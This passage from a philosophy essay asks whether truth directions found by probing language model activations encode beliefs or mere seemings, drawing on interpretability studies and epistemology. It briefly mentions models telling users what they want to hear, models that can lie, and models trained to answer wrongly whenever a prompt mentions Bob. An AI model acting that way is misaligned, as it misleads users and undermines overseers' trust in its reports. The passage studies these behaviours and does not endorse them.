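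Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that models represent the world but doubt that all of them have beliefs. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, you make a mistake by believing you are, but not by imagining it. When developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states work as they should if they improve its predictions. If a simple but false picture of the world led to better predictions than a true one, there would be nothing wrong with it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models don't generally have beliefs. They think a model might acquire them if developers rewarded it for truthful answers, trained it on text chosen for being true, or connected it to the world through a camera.

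On this account, whether a truth direction encodes beliefs depends partly on the model's history. A probe could find the same direction, with the same effects on the output, before and after the extra training, but the direction would encode beliefs only afterwards. The argument also infers the purpose of each internal state too hastily from the purpose of the training. Hearts evolved because they helped animals to reproduce, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, and a heart that can't is defective even if the animal has many offspring. If training preserved a signal because it separated true statements from false ones, that could be the signal's function, and misclassifying a statement would be a malfunction. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related argument, based on theories in which what a state represents depends on why selection favoured it.

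Rewarding truthful answers may not give a model's states the right standard either. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that people giving feedback can reward only what they believe to be true, so the training may select for agreement with them instead of truth.

### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence for internal representations strong. One of their main examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing the model's representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. They are less sure that models have beliefs, which also require stable dispositions to act. A slight change in wording can make a chatbot behave very differently, and they think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models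 have beliefs and desires.

They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that differences between conversations are no more puzzling than differences between people. Or the model might have one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and say different things without changing its beliefs. How the probe classifies a sentence could change along with the model's answers if each conversation involves a separate agent, but should stay the same if the model is only telling users what they want to hear.

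Someone can accept that models have beliefs without accepting that truth directions encode them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that language models have beliefs, mainly because of how they behave in conversation. They also argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. If a group of neurons in the shape of Argentina became active whenever you thought about Aristotle, that wouldn't show that you were thinking about Argentina. The label "Argentina" would come from the person looking at the scan, and researchers likewise call a direction "truth" because of how they labelled the training sentences.

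The use criterion partly answers this objection, because how a model uses a signal limits what we can reasonably take the signal to represent. If neurons in the shape of Argentina also fired when you planned a trip to Buenos Aires, and damage to them made you forget where the city was, their shape would no longer be our only reason for connecting them with Argentina. The other half of Cappelen and Dever's claim is harder to answer. A model's beliefs might depend on a complicated combination of processes that no single direction captures, so failing to find a truth direction wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs.

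### Belief as a network of answers

Another approach is to look for belief in how a model's answers support one another. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompts, accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents agreed on that name. Xu and colleagues conclude that answering a single question correctly, even every time, is a poor sign of robust belief. They think a robust belief belongs to a structure of related answers that fit together.

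They measure this with a score called neighbour-consistency belief. For each of 2,000 questions they collected about eight related facts, such as things one would need to know first or things that follow from the answer. Let p₀ be the proportion of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ the proportions for m related questions. The score is

p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

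The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single weak answer lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 80% and 20% of the time. The product of those four rates is 0.16, and its fourth root, the geometric mean, is about 0.63. The ordinary average is 0.75.

Xu and colleagues then took questions that each model had answered with perfect consistency, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell by 16% in the high-scoring group and by 26% in the low-scoring group. The gap was about 10 or 11 percentage points in all four models tested. Knowing the related facts therefore predicts how firmly a model keeps to an answer. The gap did not clearly change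 with model size in the Qwen2.5 series.

The score measures well-connected knowledge better than it measures belief. It counts only correct answers, so someone with an elaborate and consistent false theory would score close to zero despite having many beliefs. Xu and colleagues also asked the related questions separately, so their results don't show that the model relies on one answer to reach another. And giving way to other agents isn't always a failure, because their agreement is some evidence that they are right.

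The score also uses the model's answers rather than its activations, so it doesn't show whether a truth direction encodes beliefs. Researchers could adapt the idea by shifting the activation for one statement along the truth direction and checking whether the verdicts on dependent statements also change. This would test whether the model connects its tags, which separate accuracy scores can't measure.

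### What the criteria leave open

A signal that encoded only how true a statement appears could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. For a person with good eyesight, the way things look is usually accurate and coherent, is equally reliable across settings, and guides most of what the person does. But how things look can differ from what the person believes, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows.

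The same could happen inside a model. Suppose a model's middle layers compute how true a statement appears, and its later layers compute a verdict. The verdict matches the appearance unless the model has learned or worked out something that overrides it. Suppose also that the appearance and the verdict are both right on 990 of 1,000 test statements. The other ten appear true but are false, and the model's verdict is that they are false.

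A probe that read only the appearance would be right 99% of the time. It could also handle "not" and "and" correctly and work on every subject. If a researcher reversed the appearance of an ordinary statement, the model's verdict and answer would normally reverse too. The appearance signal would therefore do well on all four criteria, even though the model's beliefs would lie in the later verdicts. The ten statements that distinguish appearances from verdicts would barely affect the probe's score.

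Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that use requires more than influence on the output. The model must use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief", and perhaps a signal that later processing can override doesn't have that role. But this reply builds the distinction between belief and appearance into the criterion without providing a test for it.

None of the criteria requires the system to have settled the question. Someone who believes the Müller-Lyer lines are equal no longer treats their length as an open question, and will rely on their being equal until new evidence gives a reason to reconsider. The lines can still appear unequal after the person has settled that they are equal.

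### Whether inference and revision close the gap

Stricter criteria could require the model to draw inferences from whatever the signal marks as true. This requirement alone doesn't help much, because people also draw inferences from appearances and from claims they reject. Someone who hasn't measured the lines will infer from how they look that one needs a longer piece of string. A mathematician derives Russell's paradox from the naive comprehension axiom to show that the axiom is false. Belief and appearance differ in whether the system still relies on a claim after finding good reason to reject it.

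Requiring the verdicts to support one another doesn't distinguish beliefs from seemings either. On a film set, the houses look solid, their doors seem to lead into rooms, and the street looks inhabited. These appearances fit together, but the actors don't believe them.

Revision is more promising. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether their criteria should cover how a model's beliefs change over time, which may be their most important omission. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state counts as a belief only if its subject can change it in response to evidence. Helton reasons that believers ought to revise their beliefs when they meet strong evidence against them, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do.

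Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this need not rule out beliefs in language models, because models still learn from the text of a conversation even though their weights usually stay fixed after training. They suggest that a model's activations could therefore amount to beliefs even if the unchanging information in its weights could not. That fits the belief reading well, because a truth direction is a direction among activations.

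Researchers could test this by giving a model strong evidence against a statement and checking whether the statement's activation moves to the false side. If the model accepts the evidence but the activation stays on the true side, the direction probably doesn't encode what the model now believes. If the activation moves, that supports the belief reading, but the seeming reading is still possible because appearances can also change with evidence. For example, a puzzling theorem can start to look obvious once someone understands the proof.

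The test needs a separate measure of what the model accepts. Hofweber and colleagues propose one based on its output probabilities. They ask whether a claim is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The model's degree of belief is

agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to avoiding the question, its degree of belief is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

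Hofweber and colleagues point out that this won't work for a model that can lie, because it measures only what the model is inclined to say. Researchers should therefore also check what the model does when nobody asks about the claim directly. A model that has accepted that a bridge is closed should plan a route that avoids it, even if the request mentions only the destination. A truth signal that changed with the route would be better evidence of belief than one that changed only with the answer to "Is the bridge open?"

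## What philosophers take a seeming to be

If a truth direction still marks a statement as true after the model has accepted strong evidence against it, the direction might encode a seeming instead of a belief. That depends on what seemings are, which philosophers dispute. Some think a seeming is a distinct kind of experience that presents a claim as true. Others think it is only a disposition to believe the claim, or an attraction to assenting to it. Sceptics doubt that "it seems" refers to one kind of state, or that such states can play the role philosophers give them.

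Philosophers appeal to seemings mostly to justify beliefs. *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (Huemer 2007) defends the principle that if a claim seems true to you, you thereby have some justification for believing it, provided you have no defeaters. A defeater is a reason for doubt, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds. One is evidence that the claim is false, as when a stick looks bent in water but feels straight. The other is a reason not to rely on how things seem. If an object looks red and you learn that it is under red lights, you can no longer rely on how it looks, even though you haven't learned that it isn't red.

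Phenomenal conservatism would be much less plausible if seemings were beliefs. In a kind of example the encyclopedia credits to Richard Foley, a detective's evidence falls just short of justifying the belief that the butler is guilty, but the detective believes it anyway. If that belief were a seeming, it would add to its own support and could make up the shortfall. A seeming that wasn't a belief could make up the shortfall without this circularity.

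Seemings and beliefs can be different kinds of state and still share a representation. McAllister discusses Jack Lyons's point that a representation counts as a seeming or a belief because of its role in the mind, and that one representation could play both roles at once. If a model's later layers treated a statement as true whenever a truth direction marked it as true, the same signal could be both how the statement appears to the model and what the model believes. Interpreting the signal as a belief would then differ from interpreting it as a seeming only for statements that the direction marks as true but the later layers don't treat as true.

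### Seemings as experiences

*A Theory of the A Priori* (Bealer 1999) treats an intellectual seeming as a conscious episode that we can't analyse in terms of beliefs or anything simpler. One of Bealer's examples is De Morgan's laws, such as the rule that "not both P and Q" is equivalent to "not P or not Q". When people first consider such a law, it often seems neither true nor false. After a moment's reflection, it suddenly seems true.

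McAllister tries to isolate what changes in such cases by comparing seeming with imagining. If you read in a children's book that a man named Alexander lived long ago, you imagine this without taking it to describe the real world. If you then ask yourself whether a man named Alexander really lived long ago, it may well seem true. The proposition is the same in both cases, but it strikes you as how things are only in the second. McAllister calls this feature forcefulness.

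*The Intellectual Given* (Bengson 2015) gives the most detailed account. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, which a hope doesn't do even though it also has content. A perceptual experience or an intuition also presents the world as being that way, so that one has the impression that it is so. In a case that Bengson adapts from a true story, the mathematician Ramanujan notices the number 1729 on a taxi and immediately sees that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1 + 1,728 and 729 + 1,000). Bengson believes this too, but doesn't have the impression that it is so.

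Bengson gives five marks of these states, which he calls presentations. People don't consciously form them on the basis of other mental states, although unconscious processing may cause them. They can be more or less clear. People can't choose them or get rid of them by reviewing the evidence, as they sometimes can with beliefs. Presentations tend to incline people to believe what they present, and they make that belief look reasonable from the person's point of view.

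Deutsch (2019) objects that Bengson never defines "presentation" clearly enough for anyone to assess the theory. The five marks only partly answer this objection, since Bengson accepts that they may not be a complete analysis. Bengson also distinguishes presentations from seemings, on the grounds that people can always put a seeming into words but not always a presentation. This distinction matters little for truth directions, because researchers supply the words by giving the model a sentence.

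Defenders of the experience view think that seemings have a felt character. No probe can measure whether a state feels like anything, so even if a direction met every functional condition, we would not know whether the model has seemings in the full sense.

The functional conditions are still demanding:

- **Presenting as true:** the signal should depend on whether the model registers a statement as true, and not just on what the statement is about. It should be weaker when the model represents Alexander only as a character in a story.
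- **Arising unchosen:** the signal should appear as the model processes the statement, without the model first reasoning its way to a verdict, and an instruction to treat the statement as false shouldn't simply switch it off.
- **Inclining to belief:** a stronger signal should make the model more likely to accept the statement when nothing counts against it.
- **Separating from belief:** the signal should be able to stay high for a claim the model rejects, and low for a theorem it accepts only because of a proof.

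Bengson's fifth mark is the hardest to apply to language models. A model might defend an answer by writing that the answer just looks right, but it could have learned to write this from human text.

Someone can answer accurately without meeting these conditions. People with blindsight can often guess correctly about an object in front of them when made to, although they have no visual experience of it. Bengson imagines an intellectual version, in which someone forced to choose says correctly that identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), although the claim doesn't strike them as true or false. A signal that affected a model only when a researcher made it choose between "true" and "false" would resemble blindsight more than a seeming.

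### Seemings as dispositions to believe

On the dispositional view, a seeming is a disposition to believe a claim. A disposition is a tendency to do something in the right circumstances, as a glass tends to break when dropped. The view has the advantage of not requiring any special kind of experience.

The encyclopedia lists Richard Swinburne among the view's supporters. A review of his book *Epistemic Justification* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes a principle of his that is much like Huemer's. Swinburne's principle gives each basic proposition that a person believes, or is inclined to believe, a probability that matches the strength of the belief or inclination. It therefore allows beliefs to support themselves, which Huemer wants to avoid.

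Huemer argues that something can seem true to people who have no disposition to believe it. Someone who knew in advance that they would see an illusion might never be inclined to believe it, although it would look the same to them as to everyone else. Bengson gives an intellectual example. A philosopher is convinced that everything is physical, and her version of this theory rules out the possibility of zombies, beings physically identical to us but without consciousness. Zombies still seem possible to her, but she is so confident in her theory that she is no longer tempted to believe they are.

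Werner (2014), in *Seemings*, replies that this overlooks masked and finkish dispositions. A glass in bubble wrap is still fragile, but the wrapping masks its fragility by stopping it from breaking. A finkish disposition disappears in the circumstances that would reveal it. For example, a live wire is disposed to give a shock, but it loses that disposition if a safety switch cuts the current whenever someone touches it. Bengson's philosopher may likewise still be disposed to believe that zombies are possible, with her theory masking the disposition by stopping her from forming the belief.

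This is a good reply. Bengson accepts that the philosopher may have an unfelt disposition, and that every intuition may come with one. So the example counts against identifying seemings with felt inclinations, but it doesn't rule out unfelt dispositions. Tolhurst (1998), in *Seemings*, instead reserves "seeming" for states that do incline people to belief, and calls a look that doesn't a "mere appearance".

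Huemer next argues that seemings explain dispositions to believe. You are disposed to believe that there is a white cat on the couch because that is how things appear to you. If the appearance were just the disposition, this would only mean that you are disposed to believe it because you are disposed to believe it. Werner replies that an identity can be informative when people don't already know it. For example, if you wonder how an anonymous critic knows so much about a restaurant's kitchen, learning that the critic is the chef explains it.

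Werner's answer shows that the explanation needn't be empty, but it works less well if the appearance is supposed to cause the disposition, since nothing causes itself. Samuel Taylor, whom McAllister discusses, suggests that sensations cause the disposition. On his view, when people say they are inclined to believe that a white cat is on a couch because it seems so, they mean that they are having the sensations they usually have when one is there. McAllister replies that no sensations go with the thought that everything is identical to itself, yet people are inclined to believe it because it seems true. His reply matters for truth directions, which concern seemings without any sensory component.

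People can also be disposed to believe things for reasons other than their seeming true. Huemer's example is someone who is disposed to believe they will go to heaven only because they want it to be true. Werner thinks this objection rests on a misunderstanding of the view, as does the objection that dispositions lack the distinctive feel of seemings. A supporter can hold that every seeming is a disposition to believe without holding that every disposition to believe is a seeming, but they still have to explain which dispositions are seemings.

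McAllister discusses a restriction that counts felt inclinations as seemings only if they come from mental faculties designed to secure true beliefs. Andrew Cullison, who favours the experience view, points out that this gives the wrong result for a brain in a vat whose faculties nobody designed to find the truth. The restriction implies that nothing would seem true to the brain, even though its experiences could be exactly like ours. McAllister adds that the restriction also fails if a kindly demon makes people inclined to believe whatever they want and then makes all their wishes come true. Their wishful thinking would come from a faculty designed to produce true beliefs, but it still wouldn't be a seeming. McAllister concludes that the right inclinations are those caused by a claim's apparent truth. That would bring back the experience that the dispositional view was meant to avoid, so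 that view still needs a better restriction.

On this view, a direction encodes a seeming only if its signal tracks the model's readiness to accept a statement, even when something blocks acceptance. Suppose a model rejects an intuitive principle because it can derive a paradox from it. If the signal encodes a masked disposition to accept the principle, disrupting the model's information about the paradox should make the model accept it. The readiness must also come from the right source. A direction that made a model accept whatever its user hoped was true would be closer to Huemer's heaven example than to a seeming.

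The dispositional view doesn't require the signal to come before the readiness to accept, so a direction close to the model's output might qualify as a seeming. The experience view requires the signal to be a separate state that helps produce the readiness. This difference is hard to test in people, but researchers can change one activation in a model and see whether a later one changes too.

### Seemings as attractions to assent

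Ernest Sosa compares seemings to the pull people feel when they weigh reasons for and against something. In a passage McAllister quotes from *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), a person considering a question can feel pulled in opposite directions at once. For a claim to seem true is for it to attract the person's assent, though stronger attractions may outweigh that one. The attraction is already acting on the person, unlike the fragility of a glass on a shelf, which has no effect until something strikes the glass.

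Elijah Chudnoff compares such competing inclinations to vectors that add up to a single result. Suppose, for example, that the way a statement reads contributes +2 to a model's tendency to call it true, and a refutation the model has learned contributes −5. The sum is −3, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of about 0.05 that the model calls the statement true. Without the refutation, the probability would be about 0.88.

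In this example, the attraction to assent is the +2. The disposition to believe is the model's tendency to accept the statement if nothing interfered. On the experience view, the seeming is whatever earlier state produces the +2. A probe that measured the −3 would detect the model's overall verdict, which is closer to a belief.

McAllister's main objection to the view that seemings are felt attractions is that resisting an attraction feels like a struggle. Joshua Earlenbaugh and Bernard Molyneux, who identify intuitions with inclinations to believe, argue that someone who knows about an illusion is still inclined to believe it, but a stronger inclination cancels this out. They compare this to wanting cake while wanting to stay on a diet. McAllister replies that a dieter can easily tell resisting cake from not wanting any, and that looking at a familiar illusion involves no such struggle.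 His objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect unfelt contributions like those in the toy model.

Bengson objects to treating seemings as attractions to assent, because an attraction to assent is directed at an act, while an impression is directed at a claim. Being struck by a claim also seems to come before being drawn to accept it. A charismatic speaker can also draw listeners towards a claim that doesn't strike them as true. Sosa accepts that an attraction can be too strong or too weak, and that it reflects a person's rational agency. If seemings are attractions, we could then criticize people for how things seem to them, but McAllister and Bengson think people aren't at fault merely for having a seeming.

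Philosophers on both sides also appeal to which sentences sound right. Taylor thinks it sounds wrong to say that something seems true but you don't feel at all compelled to believe it. McAllister and Bengson think such sentences are fine. Farley, in *Seemings and Moore's Paradox*, argues that defining "seems" in terms of beliefs or inclinations produces sentences like G. E. Moore's "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". These examples don't settle much, since careful speakers disagree about them.

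A direction encodes an attraction only if it pushes the model towards accepting a statement and combines with pushes towards rejecting it. Its effect can be easy to miss. In the toy model, strengthening the signal by 1 would change the total from −3 to −2 and the probability of acceptance from about 0.05 to 0.12. The model would still usually reject the statement, so a researcher who recorded only its most likely answer would see no effect.

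This condition doesn't require a feeling. McGinn, in *A Philosophy of Seeming*, similarly describes a seeming as roughly an invitation to assent, which the subject may reject, and denies that it is an experience or a state of consciousness. McGinn's account is easier to apply to a language model than Sosa's own.

### Doubts about seemings

In *Boghossian, Müller-Lyer, the Parrot, and the Nazi*, Williamson reports finding no conscious impressions that come before a disposition to believe. On this view, when a car appears to be coming towards someone, their vision is just disposing them to believe that one is. Someone who suspects an illusion may resist the disposition, but still has it. Williamson treats paradoxes the same way. People can still be tempted to accept a principle that leads to a paradox, perhaps because it comes from a mental shortcut that is usually reliable, and the principle's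 seeming true is just this temptation.

This undermines the usual argument from persistence. The Müller-Lyer illusion shows that appearances can outlast beliefs, but separating appearances from dispositions to believe would require an appearance that outlasts the disposition too. Paul Boghossian, Williamson's opponent, argues that people very familiar with the illusion could lose the disposition but keep the appearance. Williamson replies that Boghossian gives no evidence for this. Some experiments suggest that the appearance can also fade, sometimes almost to nothing.

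Boghossian also points out that parrots are subject to the illusion, and presumes that we should be reluctant to attribute dispositions to believe to them. But when researchers asked a grey parrot called Alex which of two coloured lines was bigger or smaller, he answered with about 80% accuracy, and Williamson thinks it natural to explain this by saying that Alex had beliefs about the lines. Animals are thought to experience the illusion because they act as though one line were longer, but they would act the same way if they believed it was. Similarly, when a language model calls a false statement true, its answer could express either a belief or an appearance.

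Researchers could use a model's activations to test for the kind of state Williamson denies. They would need to find a signal that stays strong for a statement the model rejects, even when removing the model's reasons against the statement doesn't make the model more likely to accept it. But such a signal would not incline the model to believe the statement, so it might look more like a record of how the statement reads than a seeming. If every strong signal came with some readiness to accept the statement, Williamson's simpler description would be enough.

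In *Not So Phenomenal!*, Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that "it seems" reports a special state. They suggest it may mean roughly that something favours a claim from someone's perspective, whether or not that person believes it. On that account, a direction would need to track how well the model's information supports a statement to encode seemings, and researchers wouldn't need to look for a further state of appearing true.

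McAllister assumes, admittedly without a full defence, that one kind of state is present whenever something seems true. The encyclopedia describes Michael DePaul's objection that intuitions, perceptions, memories and self-awareness have nothing interesting in common. Its reply is that each of these states inclines people to believe its content, and that this differs from being inclined to believe something because one wants it to be true or wants to fit in. If DePaul is right, a model could have several kinds of seeming, each with its own direction, and a probe's failure to transfer between topics wouldn't be evidence against the view that truth directions encode seemings.

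Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument is that seemings can't justify beliefs as easily as many philosophers think, even if they exist. Suppose two sticks look exactly the same length. Before anyone looks, the probability that they match exactly is 0.00001, and the probability that they are merely close is 0.01. There is a 50% chance that your eyesight is perfect, in which case sticks look equal only if they are. If your eyesight is imperfect, matching sticks look equal 90% of the time and close ones 10% of the time. The probabilities of the three ways in which the sticks could look equal are

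close, imperfect eyesight: 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005

matching, imperfect eyesight: 0.5 × 0.00001 × 0.9 = 0.0000045

matching, perfect eyesight: 0.5 × 0.00001 × 1 = 0.000005

The probability that the sticks match, given that they look equal, is therefore 0.0000095 / 0.0005095, or slightly less than 2%.

This is a problem for the claim that a seeming gives enough justification for belief unless there is a defeater, but not for Huemer's weaker principle, because the appearance still makes a match about 1,900 times more probable than before. Another of their examples does challenge the weaker principle. If it seemed to someone that there were no seemings, that seeming would guarantee that there was at least one.

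The sticks also show why a direction that encodes how true statements appear needn't encode how probable they are. Such a direction could put "the sticks are exactly the same length" far on the true side, even though a model that accounted for how rare exact matches are would give the statement a probability of only 2%.

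## The case that truth directions encode seemings

A claim can seem true to someone who hasn't yet decided whether to believe it. Truth directions appear at a similar stage in a language model, while it is reading a statement and before it gives a verdict. No one seems to have argued in print that truth directions encode seemings, so this section reconstructs the argument from experiments on models and philosophers' accounts of seemings. The closest published work, *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions*, is about the "intuitive" answers models give to thought experiments rather than the models' activations.

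### What happens when a model reads a statement

Marks and Tegmark recorded a model's activations at the full stops of statements. They didn't ask the model whether the statements were true, but the activations for true and false statements still separated. In philosophy, to entertain a proposition is to think of it, without necessarily taking a view on it. According to *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude*, to judge is to entertain a proposition and affirm it, and to believe is to be disposed to do both. On that analysis, a belief is a standing disposition, so an activation that exists only while a model processes one sentence can't be a belief. It could be a seeming, since a seeming can arise as soon as someone considers a claim.

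The belief reading can also explain the timing. Someone who already believes that Paris is in France will recognize a sentence saying so as true when they read it, and the signal in the model might similarly be a belief becoming active. So the timing only slightly favours the seeming reading.

The same article distinguishes considering a proposition, to settle whether to believe it, from merely contemplating it. This might explain why Poulis and colleagues found very different truth directions for bare statements and for statements inside a question about their correctness. One direction could encode how a statement strikes the model as it reads, and the other how it strikes the model when it has to judge whether the statement is correct. But the difference may be better explained by the model preparing to write an answer, because leaving out the word "Answer:" brought the directions close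 together again even though the question was still there.

The signal also has some of the features that Bengson's *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry* attributes to intuitions, such as coming in degrees and inclining people to believe. An activation's position along a truth direction varies by degrees. The model computes this position before answering, and when Marks and Tegmark changed it, the model often changed its answer. But the comparison requires more than variation in position. If position measures how strongly a statement seems true, statements further along the direction should also be harder for the model to reject.

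Finally, the signal can differ from the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned Bob, and some probes still mostly tracked the truth. Perhaps the right answer still seemed right to the model, but later processing overrode this. The belief reading explains the result at least as well, though, because liars also say things they don't believe. Evidence would favour seemings over beliefs only if it showed that the signal differed from what the model accepts, not just from what it writes.

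The seeming reading has a clear advantage over the belief reading because it requires less of the model. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only to predict text has beliefs, because nothing need be wrong with its internal states when they are false. That doubt doesn't extend to seemings, which are states that present a statement as true, because nobody is at fault merely for having one. A model trained only to predict text could therefore have seemings even if it lacked beliefs. This removes an objection, but it isn't evidence that models have seemings.

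It is also unclear which seemings truth directions would encode. Hunt points out that Bealer limits intuitions to propositions that are necessary and that people can know without observation. This includes "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" but not "Paris is in France", which seems true to a person because they remember it. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from comparisons of numbers to Spanish vocabulary, so if their direction encodes seemings, it must encode something that intellectual seemings share with memory seemings. McAllister thinks there is such a thing, but other philosophers doubt it.

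### Representing a statement as true

A truth direction can't encode the whole of a seeming. Suppose that we could write the activation at the end of a statement as

activation = c + vθ

where θ is the truth direction, v is a number, and c is everything else. If v is 2 for both "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", nobody could tell from the 2 which city the sentence was about. That information is in c. Real activations may not divide so neatly, but the direction can add at most a value to what the rest of the activation represents.

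We could interpret the value in two ways. It might be part of the content, so that the model represents both that Paris is in France and that this is true. Or it might be the manner in which the model represents the content, so that the model represents Paris's being in France *as* true. Gregory's *Perception, Force, and Content* explains a similar distinction using assertions. Someone who asserts that 2 + 2 = 4 and someone who supposes it for the sake of argument have the same content in mind, but only the assertion has the force of presenting it as true. *Presentational Phenomenology* traces the distinction between manner and content in mental states to Husserl. For example, perceiving that the sky is blue and recollecting that it is blue differ in manner but not in content.

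If seemings are experiences that present claims as true, the value along a truth direction has to be a manner of representing a claim. Adding "this is true" to the claim's content wouldn't be enough, because people can imagine that a claim is true without its seeming true to them. If the value only added to the content, something else would have to determine whether the extended claim seemed true to the model, and researchers should look for that instead.

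The other accounts of seemings are less demanding. If a seeming is a disposition to believe, either interpretation of the value works, as long as a higher value makes the model more likely to accept the statement. If a seeming is an attraction to assent, the value is like a weight on one side of a balance. It pushes the model toward assent but isn't a claim about anything, so this account also fits the manner interpretation better.

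Gregory also defends the possibility that nobody could be in a state with exactly the content of your present visual experience without things looking that way to them. Visualizing a table has something in common with seeing one, but the image may never match the full content of the experience. If statements were like this, a probe would have no separate value to find. But Gregory contrasts perceptual contents with ordinary ones, such as that Sheffield is hilly, which people can believe, deny or merely suppose. Marks and Tegmark changed models' labels for many different statements by adding the same vector, which suggests that models also keep the value fairly separate from the content.

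Their experiment doesn't establish that the value is a manner, however, because the model had to answer TRUE or FALSE. A direction that encoded only the concept of truth might have made the word "TRUE" more likely without changing how the model represented the statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad used a test that avoids this problem. They shifted the activation at the end of an unfinished sentence such as "The city of Riga is in" and measured the change in the log probability of the right ending, "Latvia". They did the same for a random ending of equal length, and repeated both measurements with the shift reversed. The effect specific to the right ending is

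(change for right ending − change for random ending, adding the direction) − (the same difference, subtracting it)

Suppose that adding the direction raises the right ending by 0.3 and the random one by 0.1, while subtracting it lowers the right ending by 0.2 and leaves the random one unchanged. The right ending's change relative to the random one is 0.2 when the direction is added and −0.2 when it is subtracted, so the effect is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then divided this effect by the variation their statistical model left unexplained. With their strongest shift, the average across models and datasets was 0.44 for their own direction, 0.41 for Bürger and colleagues' direction, and 0.16 for the mass-mean direction.

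So truth directions can influence which facts a model writes, even when the word "true" isn't one of the options. But the score ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made right endings less likely would score just as well. Also, "The city of Riga is in" is incomplete and makes no claim that could seem true, so the shift might instead have affected whether the model was trying to write accurately. A more informative test would shift the activation of a complete statement, then give the model a task that depends on the statement but never mentions truth.

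### Why contrast-consistent search favours beliefs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction whose outputs for opposite answers add up to 1. Settled beliefs usually fit this pattern, because someone who has accepted one answer has rejected the other. Seemings often don't, because both answers can seem true, or neither. If you write one third as 0.333… and multiply by three, it can seem that 0.999… equals 1. But the digits can also make 0.999… seem less than 1, even after you've learned the proof. And to most people, 43 × 57 = 2,451 seems neither true nor false until they work it out.

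If a probe's outputs measured how strongly each answer seemed true, the CCS loss would penalize both kinds of case heavily.

| Case | Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer accepted, the other rejected | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Both answers seem true | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Neither answer seems true | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

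CCS will therefore tend to find a direction for beliefs rather than one for seemings, if the model has both. The coherence criterion that Herrmann and Levinstein propose has a similar bias, since a direction that accurately recorded conflicting seemings would fail it. If CCS finds a direction that respects negation, that is weak evidence against the seeming reading, because the method would have passed over a direction that didn't.

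The bias may be small in practice. If seemings conflict on one question in 100 and behave like settled beliefs on the rest, their average loss is about 0.01. That is four times the loss for beliefs but far below the 0.25 of a probe that always outputs 0.5. If the model had no direction for beliefs, or only a faint one, CCS could easily find the seemings instead. Researchers mostly train CCS on clear-cut questions, where both answers rarely seem true. The difference would matter much only if they trained or tested it on paradoxes and hard sums.

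Probes trained with labels don't have to satisfy the negation rule, but researchers still label every statement true or false. A probe trained only on such statements gets no examples of what happens in the model when a statement seems neither true nor false.

### A third class of statement

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class for statements that are neither true nor false for a model. They count a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly enough, and neither if it supports neither strongly enough. Nobody knows exactly what these models learned, so to write statements for the third class, the researchers made up names that imitate the letter patterns of real ones. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is about a city and a country that don't exist, so a model can hardly have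 learned whether it is true. They did the same with medicines and English nouns, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The older probes often classified these statements confidently as true or false, even after the researchers gave them a way to abstain. Some probes also confidently classified words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence was complete enough to be true or false. This fits poorly with every reading except the correlate one, because a statement can't be believed or seem true before it is complete. But a probe trained on final words may simply give meaningless outputs on earlier ones.

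The new method trains three linear probes, for "true", "false" and "neither", each to separate its class from the other two. It uses the activations of all the words in a sentence, learns which ones are informative, and combines the three outputs into probabilities. It classified the statements better than the older probes and transferred better to new subjects. Asking the models directly didn't work well, because they tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

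Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one axis. They measured the effective rank of the "true" and "false" directions, which is 1 if the directions lie along the same line and 2 if they are at right angles and equally long. The average was 1.93 for their method and 1.73 for a simpler three-class probe that used only the last word. If they're right, a statement could score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood, as the seeming reading requires for claims that seem neither true nor false.

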